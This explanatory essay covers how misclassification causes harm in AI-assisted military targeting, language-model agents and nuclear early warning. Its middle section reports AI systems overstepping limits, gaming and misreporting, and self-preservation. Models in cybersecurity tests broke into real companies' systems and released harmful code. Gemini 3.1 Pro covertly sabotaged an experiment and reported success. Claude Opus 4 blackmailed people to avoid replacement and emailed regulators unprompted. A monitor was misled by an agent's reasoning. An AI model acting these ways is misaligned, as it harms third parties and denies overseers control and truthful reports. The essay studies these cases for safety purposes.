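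Death counts vary and don't all cover the same people. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, Albergotti reports more than 150 deaths, and Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports more than 175 pupils and staff killed.

### Who or what was at fault

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Reuters later found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. The sources add that the military mainly uses AI to identify moving or unknown targets, while the compound was a known, fixed site.

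The best-supported explanation of the wrong label is that one or more people let a database entry go out of date, much as in Belgrade, which could happen without a learned model misreading anything. This doesn't settle whether AI contributed to the attack. According to The Decoder, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked within Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Public reports don't establish whether the school was among them. A program that ranks database entries will rank an outdated one along with the rest, because it can't detect a false label unless somebody gives it newer evidence.

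The speed that AI makes possible, which critics often blame, explains less about the error at Minab than it seems to. If checking one target takes an hour, 125 analysts could check 1,000 in an eight-hour shift. The building had been on a target list for years, so they could have checked it long before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. Still, a staff preparing 1,000 strikes is less likely to stop and question any one of them than a staff preparing ten.

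A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This general defense does not address whether the software was supposed to detect stale entries, which matters because of the reports about Minab.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether AI has changed the rate of mistakes. In November 2026, Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the first attempt to compare a whole campaign before and after AI was introduced. It compares alleged US strikes and reported civilian harm in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's image-recognition models reached an American base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026)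 summarises the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are due to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

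The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The reported proportions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and at least 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four. The counts also include strikes that harmed bystanders near correctly identified targets, so they don't measure misidentification alone.

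A strong rival explanation is that the United States loosened its rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

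Both changes would likely lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI. They also came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes months under the looser rules. The number of strikes the US military declared was also rising, from about 15 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, and nearly all of these came before Maven could have had any effect.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes. The headline of his article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gives the order of events correctly but suggests that AI caused the rise, which the figures can't establish. His more modest claim, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported. Maven was meant to help find more targets more quickly, so it may well have contributed to the increase in strikes, but nobody can say by how much.

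A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon keeps the information needed for this comparison secret, and sometimes may not have it. In February 2024 American aircraft carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official later said that Maven had helped choose targets. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military acknowledged that one of the strikes had probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, but said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that strike.

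A case from Syria shows that AI can contribute to a mistaken attack without misclassifying anything. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger called Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

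Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people inside as enemies, and Shabibi's account doesn't indicate that the software made that judgment. But without Maven, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

More detections can therefore lead to more mistakes even when each decision is as careful as before. If AI halves the share of strikes that are wrong but triples the number of strikes, wrong strikes rise by 50%, even though the air force has become more accurate. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If one in 200 of those strikes had hit a misidentified target, there would have been about 67 wrong strikes.

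### Using AI to look for mistakes

Lewis concludes from his work on Afghanistan that, because people cause so much harm by misidentifying targets, software that detects what they have missed could save many lives. He and colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, have proposed programs that would compare the latest images with those used in planning, watch for civilians entering the area, and warn the crew when something no longer fits. Maven quickly detected a shepherd whom an analyst had been slow to notice, which suggests that parts of this are feasible.

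The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want target lists automatically compared with services such as Google Maps. Minab is a good test of this idea because the evidence against targeting the site was public. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, of which 10 are out of date in a way that matters. A program catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or about 50. Analysts then have 59 entries to investigate, which would take 15 people about a day at two hours per entry.

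Only about 15% of these flags would be right, but the false alarms would do little harm because the program is looking for mistakes in a target list. An analyst would spend two hours on each one, and the attack would be delayed, but the target is a building and can't move. When a program searches for couriers or militants instead, a false alarm can end in an innocent person's death. The same imperfect technology is therefore much safer when used to decide which attacks to hold back than when used to choose whom to attack.

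The program would still have limits. An enemy could register a barracks as a school, and someone would then have to find out what the building was. One of the ten bad entries would get through, and commanders might be more confident about it because the program had not flagged it. Above all, somebody has to receive the warning. The analyst at Minab noticed the change without AI, and an AI alert in the same unconnected tool would have been just as useless.

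No army has published a field trial in which an AI targeting system reduced civilian harm. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which get enormous attention for individual accidents but crash less often than human drivers. The comparison may prove right, but robotaxi companies have published crash data that outsiders can examine, and no military has released comparable data. The case for AI as a safeguard rests on sensible reasoning, some anecdotes, and the fact that humans' record could be much better.

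### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. The law of war does not require them to be right every time. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers the verification rule binding as customary law.

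*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirm that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked. The duty concerns a particular person or object, so an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check that the vehicle in view is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

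The duty also continues until the attack begins. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals that require attackers to keep reassessing a target with current intelligence, even if it is on an approved target list. By that standard, the old database entry alone could not have justified the Minab strike. Whether the strike broke the law depends on what checks were feasible and what the commanders knew, which the unpublished findings might show.

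Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation, and under the Pentagon's manual, being a man of military age is not enough. Israel's Supreme Court has required "most thoroughly verified" information before an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. If officers really approved Lavender's names after 20 seconds and a check of the target's sex, they are unlikely to have met the court's standard.

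Sari thinks the level of certainty required for an attack should vary with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. Setting a classifier's threshold according to the harm from each kind of error leads to a similar conclusion.

An autonomous weapon complicates the duty because it chooses the particular target after launch. The Harpy drone, one of two designs Sari compares, looks for radar signals that match a library of enemy air-defence systems. Its operators decide in advance that such radars are lawful targets, and the drone only has to find one. The signal it detects is also what makes the radar a target, and the drone breaks off if the signal stops.

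Sari's second design is a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. It would search an area for several kinds of vehicle, rank those it finds and attack them. It would have to identify a mobile artillery piece, for example, from learned visual features, so its mistakes would depend on how reliably those features indicate the real vehicle. It would also have to follow the right vehicle until impact. As an army delegates more of the target selection, fulfilling its legal duty depends more on the classifier.

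The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the legal judgments to a machine. An operator who activates a weapon that selects its own targets must therefore judge whether every strike it might make in its area and period of operation would be lawful. Sari objects that the operator can't verify a target at that moment because no specific target exists yet. He argues that if only people may verify targets, every such weapon is illegal, which the ICRC does not claim. In his view, a machine may perform any part of the duty to verify that it can perform to the standard the law sets for people. If a person could feasibly verify the target more reliably, the duty requires using a person, all else being equal.

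Sari's argument about timing is convincing, at least for a weapon that roams among varied objects. In an empty stretch of sea, the ICRC's approach seems workable because an operator can reasonably judge in advance everything the weapon is likely to encounter. But Sari's own test is hard to apply. He suggests that a weapon could comply with the legal presumption in favour of civilians by not firing whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if the confidence is accurate where the weapon will be used, and Maven's uneven record in new terrain suggests that an army would have to test this first.

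Judging whether a strike would kill a disproportionate number of bystanders also requires knowing the actual target and its surroundings. Sari describes three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person to judge, which slows the attack. It can make the judgment itself, which current AI cannot do well. Its designers can also program it to break off the attack whenever civilians may be at risk, which makes it less useful in battle but is the safest choice when the classifier is uncertain.

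### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, but it imposes other checks. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. Developers must test them in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and retest them after significant changes, such as further training of a learned model. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator.

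Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the special review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military needs. The directive also leaves reviewers a good deal of discretion, since it does not set a maximum error rate or define how much human judgment is "appropriate".

The larger gap is that the special review applies to weapons, so software that helps people choose targets, like Maven, doesn't need it, even though Maven can influence thousands of attacks. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticizes the lack of any rule requiring the military, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

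An international agreement on autonomous weapons may also fail to cover programs that only identify targets. Bot Mutiny relays The Intercept's point that the United Nations definition excludes these programs. An agreement based on that definition would not cover Lavender, as +972's sources describe it, or the database that still listed a school in Minab as a naval facility.

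## AI agents that misread their situation

A language-model agent forms a view of its whole situation from text and acts on it, often hundreds of times, whereas a missile battery or a fraud detector sorts one kind of case into a few fixed classes. Software gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as opening a file or sending an email. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the record and gives everything back to the model, which writes the next command.

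An AI agent classifies its situation without producing a score, such as 0.74, that anybody can inspect. Its next command depends on whether it treats a computer as part of a test or as somebody's property, an action as permitted or forbidden, and a person's conduct as innocent or criminal. Its early conclusions stay in the record it reads at later steps. An air-defense battery can score each new aircraft afresh, but an agent that wrongly concludes in its first hour that nothing around it is real may act on that conclusion for the rest of the day.

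### Exercises that reached real companies

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

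The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which test hacking skill by asking a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it took the target to be | Evidence against this | Harm |
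|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company taking part in the exercise | Live user data, and no sign that anyone had given permission | Copied user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Genuine security certificates, real websites, outside computers responding | Released harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers; reached a security firm's live database |
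| Internal research model | Other contestants' machines in a sealed copy of the internet | Genuine certificates, a real company's name | Broke into one outside party's systems and downloaded files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Signs, which it briefly noted, that they might be unrelated | Changed a system's settings and read one person's private information |

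The damage could have been worse. The harmful code was public for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 computers belonged to security firms that run new software to inspect it.

The models had some reason to accept what the prompt stated. These exercises imitate real networks, so a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a target is real. But evidence against the prompt's statement accumulated. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, releasing its code would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A model's training text ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look fake to it.

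Anthropic suggests another possible cause in a fuller assessment from September. Much of the models' training takes place in simulations, so they may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. This would be a base-rate error. Suppose 99% of an agent's training tasks were simulated, and it then sees evidence ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If it starts from the training base rate, it will put the chance that the internet is real at about 9%, compared with about 91% if it starts from even odds.

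### Did the models believe what they wrote?

The July report attributed most of the harm to the models' false beliefs about what was real. In September Anthropic partly withdrew that claim, because it had inferred the models' beliefs from their stated reasoning alone. By then it had run experiments that come close to testing whether a model that classified its situation correctly would still have caused the harm. Researchers cut off the record of an incident before a key step, changed the evidence and let the model continue from there many times.

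The internal research model's behaviour depended on how it classified the target. It backed off in every replay in which researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and in none in which they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. In the incident itself, the model stopped after recognising a real company's name, but that may have been luck. In unaltered replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 57% chance of continuing past 100 actions and a 6% chance of continuing past 500. If the same bias affected every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

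Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly classified the company as real but wrongly classified the attack as permitted. The July report calls it the only model that kept attacking after learning that its target was probably real, but the model also wrote that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Further proof that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against its website from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and nearly all of that remaining activity was only reading. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was also careless, since it raised the question of permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

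The early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have made the same mistake about permission. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic's assessment of this incident is only provisional.

I don't think anyone can yet say whether Mythos 5 misjudged its situation. When researchers showed other copies of the model the evidence piece by piece, without the context, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified it as real about 1% of the time. In replays, stronger evidence that the environment was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised how often it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly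 45% of replays, about as often as before, which suggests that the classification made little difference. But when the record included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

The fault may lie in the threshold for acting. In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It gave 5%, then 1 or 2% when they asked why it was continuing. Even if 5% was an honest and reasonable estimate, continuing would minimize expected harm only if attacking a real company were less than 19 times as bad as needlessly failing an exercise (0.95 divided by 0.05), and it is surely much worse than that. At 1%, the limit would be 99 times, which still seems too low for releasing harmful code to the public.

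*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a model that understood its situation and acted against instructions anyway. In a simulated AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, and the project leader told it the decision was final. It secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported a success. When asked directly, it admitted that it had put its own assessment above her instructions and hidden what it did. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, though not in the run described here, it wrote that the scenario might be a test. Understanding the situation more accurately would not have prevented this sabotage, so the case doesn't count as harm through misclassification.

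It is harder to tell whether the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, in July 2026 misread their situation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one agent entered an outside system because the system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. That looks like reward hacking, but the motive alone doesn't show whether the agent treated the intrusion as permitted.

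Anthropic's findings about its own models also need independent confirmation, particularly because it relied heavily on other language models to grade the replays. METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic in November 2026, but it covers the pace of the company's AI research and is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

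### When a model says the scenario is real

In an earlier experiment, in June 2025, Anthropic tested models as agents in fictional companies, and some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said it was really deployed, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, considers this a bad sign for future safety tests.

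Suppose a model labels 90% of tests and 10% of real jobs as tests, and that it blackmails someone 6.5% of the time when it labels a situation a test and 55% of the time when it labels it real. It would blackmail someone in about 11% of tests (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55%) but in about 50% of comparable real situations. Developers relying on the tests would badly underestimate the danger.

All those scenarios were simulated, so the model was wrong whenever it called one real. But if it blackmailed someone at a real company, that would not count as harm through misclassification, because the model would be correct in calling the situation real.

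The 2026 incidents suggest the opposite. Anthropic built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident and measured how often models took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of these harmful runs, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. The rates are limited evidence of how the models would treat real targets, because the situation was in fact fake and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

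Calling something a test was associated with better behaviour in 2025 and worse behaviour in 2026. The two results are compatible if "test" can mean either an examination of the model's behaviour or a game with nothing at stake. The same ambiguity affects simulated nuclear crises, where a language model might escalate because it treats the war as a game.

The two rates from 2025 are also weaker evidence than they appear. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that they deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real jobs usually offer other options. The researchers also sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so writing "this is real" may not have caused the blackmail, since something else may have led to both.

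A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. To measure this, researchers give the model a question containing a clue to an answer, pick out the cases where the clue changed its answer, and count how often its reasoning mentions the clue. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, Anthropic concluded from such tests that its models' reasoning was far from perfectly faithful. The 55% and 6.5% are therefore based on what the model said about its situation, and its behaviour may have depended on something it didn't say.

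### Suspecting the user of a crime

An agent can also cause harm by wrongly deciding that the people it works for are criminals. The same system card describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 managed information for a fictional drug company and found evidence that executives were falsifying clinical trial safety data. The model, which had been instructed to "act boldly" in service of its values, emailed American regulators and copied in a news outlet before the user could intervene. In similar tests, it locked users out of systems.

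Anthropic wrote that whistleblowing by an AI agent might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. An agent may see a payment to a director but not the contract that explains it, and someone with a grudge could plant a forged memo. The agent can't take back an email to a regulator or journalist once somebody has read it.

Serious fraud is rare in ordinary office work, so even a careful agent could make mostly false accusations, as with mass screening for terrorists. Sending suspicions to a company's lawyer first would make these errors much less harmful, although a dishonest company might then suppress accurate reports.

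According to the system card, Anthropic found 58 conversations in a test set of 414 in which Opus 4 took a surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 36 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These actions included many things besides reporting suspected crimes, so the figures don't show how often the models reported them.

Newer models also act on suspicions of fraud, though not consistently. Lynch and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it sent investors misleading figures and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet, refusing only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it also sent the figures, but after finding stronger evidence it told the company's lawyer and then warned investors, even though the founder had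 ordered it to stop.

Besides covert sabotage, Lynch and colleagues counted how often models in the simulated laboratory overrode their users by blocking or changing the experiment without permission, but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 in 5 each. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work.

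They also can't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent person. The fraud was real at both the drug company and the founder's company, so an agent that reported it had classified it correctly. Measuring false accusations would take scenarios where the files look incriminating but have an innocent explanation, ideally one the agent could find by asking.

### Keeping permission outside the agent

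The simplest protection against these misjudgements is to limit the harm they can do. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues that authorisation belongs in the infrastructure and should not depend on the model's reading of its situation. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation works well for a test, but an agent that books travel or answers customers has to reach real people, so its judgement still matters.

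Clearer instructions don't reliably prevent these errors. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic had better results from training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 that received more of this training showed less biased reasoning in simulated tests.

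A second program can monitor the agent, but the agent's explanations may mislead it too. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that accepts the agent's account will tend to repeat the agent's mistake, much as the Patriot crew's check repeated the computer's error. But removing the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss harm. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written that it was causing harm.

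## Nuclear early warning and automated escalation

A faulty target list can cause many wrong strikes, but a single false alarm from a nuclear early-warning system could kill millions of people if a government launched its missiles in response. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call this an inadvertent attack, because the country that launches believes it is striking back. They distinguish it from an accidental or unauthorised launch, which happens without an order from the leadership, and from a deliberate first strike by a country that understands the situation correctly.

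### Launch on warning

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The United States and Russia keep this option because each has many missiles in silos whose locations the other knows. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) estimates that the two countries keep hundreds of weapons on high alert and notes that they would have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

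A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one country to the other, and much less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. In that time, sensors have to detect the missile, officers have to check the report and brief the leader, and any order has to reach the launch crews. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues (2013) gives estimates, drawn from earlier studies, of how long a leader would have left to decide in a crisis.

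| Country warned | Apparent source of the attack | Time to decide, best guess (range) | False alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land | 20 minutes (15 to 25.5) | 0.3% |
| United States | Submarine | 3 minutes (0 to 5.5) | 40% |
| Russia | Land | 16 minutes (9 to 23) | 1% |
| Russia | Submarine | Almost none (0 to 1) | Nearly all |

The last column is based on the researchers' assumptions that officers take 3.5 minutes on average to clear up a false alarm and that the times follow an exponential distribution. The share still unresolved after w minutes is then e^(−w/3.5). Officers would almost certainly clear up a false alarm within 20 minutes, but there is a good chance they would not do so within three.

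If the threshold for launching is set by weighing the harm from each kind of error, a leader should wait unless the attack is almost certain. When an attack is real, launching at once does not stop the warheads already in flight. It only saves some silo-based missiles from being destroyed on the ground, and a country with submarines at sea could retaliate without them. Launching in response to a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

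Defenders of launch on warning reply that it deters attack, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike. This argument is stronger for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles, than for the United States. But this deterrence works only if the enemy believes the leader would launch on a warning, and a leader who really would might also launch on a false one.

### Four false alarms

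On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The warning came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the flying command post took off without the president. After six minutes, leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

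A technician had loaded a tape of a training exercise into a live NORAD computer. (The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives a slightly different cause, the routine testing of an overworked computer.) The attack looked convincing because the exercise was designed to seem real. But the tape affected only the computer, and neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Officers were also sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD then made it impossible to run training tapes on the main system.

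The next false alarm came from a 47-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the circuits worked. In 1980 the chip began inserting the digit 2 into this number at random. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed, using declassified documents and the Senate's inquiry, Hart and Goldwater's *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*.

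At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. According to the senators' account, the command's staff called NORAD, which had detected nothing. The command's duty officer nevertheless sent the bomber crews to start their engines. At one point, a screen in the Pentagon appears to have indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. NORAD judged the data false at about 2:40, yet nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to the second of three levels, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began.

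The fault recurred on 6 June, after NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, although a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that this alarm did not reach the second level. According to Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that automated warnings might sometimes mislead but that there was no chance of anyone taking "irretrievable actions" on ambiguous computer data. Both alarms partly support him, since starting an engine is reversible. They also show that people with access to correct sensor data kept responding to false data on their screens.

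Both American errors came from the computers rather than the sensors, but a Soviet false alarm in 1983 came from the sensors themselves. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, new early-warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more. The satellites detected missiles by their bright exhaust, and sunlight reflected from high clouds had resembled it. This was a distribution shift, because the designers had not prepared for that alignment of the sun, the clouds and a satellite.

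US-Soviet relations were bad at the time, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe and preparations for a NATO exercise. But Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker, reported a false alarm because he distrusted the satellites and thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

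People often credit Petrov with saving the world, but specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself. His job was to report to commanders, who would then have reported to the leadership. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disagrees, because the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Petrov's reasoning was sound but would not have worked for every false alarm. He doubted this one partly because the satellites reported so few missiles, whereas NORAD's computers had reported 1,400 in a false alarm four years earlier.

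On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the operators had not received the notice. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, which he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which warning sensors led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

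A second sensor of the same quality might not have helped in 1995, because it would have detected the same rocket. The useful independent evidence was the notice from Norway. As with the school in Minab, somebody had the information that would have corrected the error, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it.

### The yearly risk

The yearly risk of inadvertent war is roughly the product of three numbers:

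risk = λ × s × ℓ

Here λ is the number of false alarms a year, s is the chance that a false alarm passes cross-checking and reaches the leadership, and ℓ is the chance that the leadership then launches. With 100 false alarms a year, a 1 in 10,000 chance that each passes the checks and reaches the leadership, and a 1 in 10 chance of a launch, the risk would be 0.1% a year. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk.

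When a sensor reports a possible attack, US command centres hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they move to a Threat Assessment Conference. Only a high-confidence warning leads to the third level, a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president.

Barrett and colleagues use figures that show 43 to 255 first-level conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, 999 in total, plus six at the second level and none at the third. Hart and Goldwater counted far more first-level conferences, about 1,500 to 2,000 a year in 1979 and 1980, but only a small fraction concerned a possible threat to North America. The figures Barrett and colleagues use probably leave out the routine conferences. NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s, so nobody outside the military knows whether false alarms have since become rarer.

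These figures are weaker evidence about the danger than they seem. None of the 999 alarms reached the president, but the true share that would do so could be as high as 0.3%, which would still produce no cases in 999 about one time in 20. At 143 alarms a year, a false alarm would then reach the president about every two years. The number of second-level conferences is also a poor measure of how often sensors confirmed one another, because the Pentagon's duty officer called one on 3 June 1980 when no sensor had detected anything.

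Bayes' rule implies that a peacetime warning is probably false, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack and the base rate is therefore close to zero. If an attack occurred every 1,000 years on average and the system were certain to detect it, only about one in 143,000 first-level alarms and about one in 860 second-level alarms would be real.

### Independent sensors and crises

Checking each alarm against an independent sensor greatly reduces false warnings of attack. Suppose satellites and radars each produce 100 false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts 3.5 minutes. If the alarms are unrelated, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm will overlap only about once in seven and a half years. But if just one satellite alarm in 100 has a cause that also misleads the radars, such as a scientific rocket, both will report the same false attack about once a year. Adding more sensors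 does little to prevent errors with a shared cause. Better notice of launches helps prevent false alarms from rockets, and keeping test data off live computers helps prevent tests from being mistaken for attacks.

A crisis increases ℓ because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a warning. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack during a three-week crisis. At the American rate of the late Cold War, the expected number of false second-level alarms in that time would be about 0.05. A second-level alarm would then have about a one in six chance of being real, compared with one in 860 in peacetime. Leaders would have reason to take it more seriously, but it would still probably be false.

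Crises also weaken the cross-check. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, Blair found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning other evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, strategic intelligence already counted as one, so a single faulty sensor could complete the pair. NORAD could also treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. This makes some sense as a precaution, but it means that a broken radar could raise confidence in a warning when it should reduce it.

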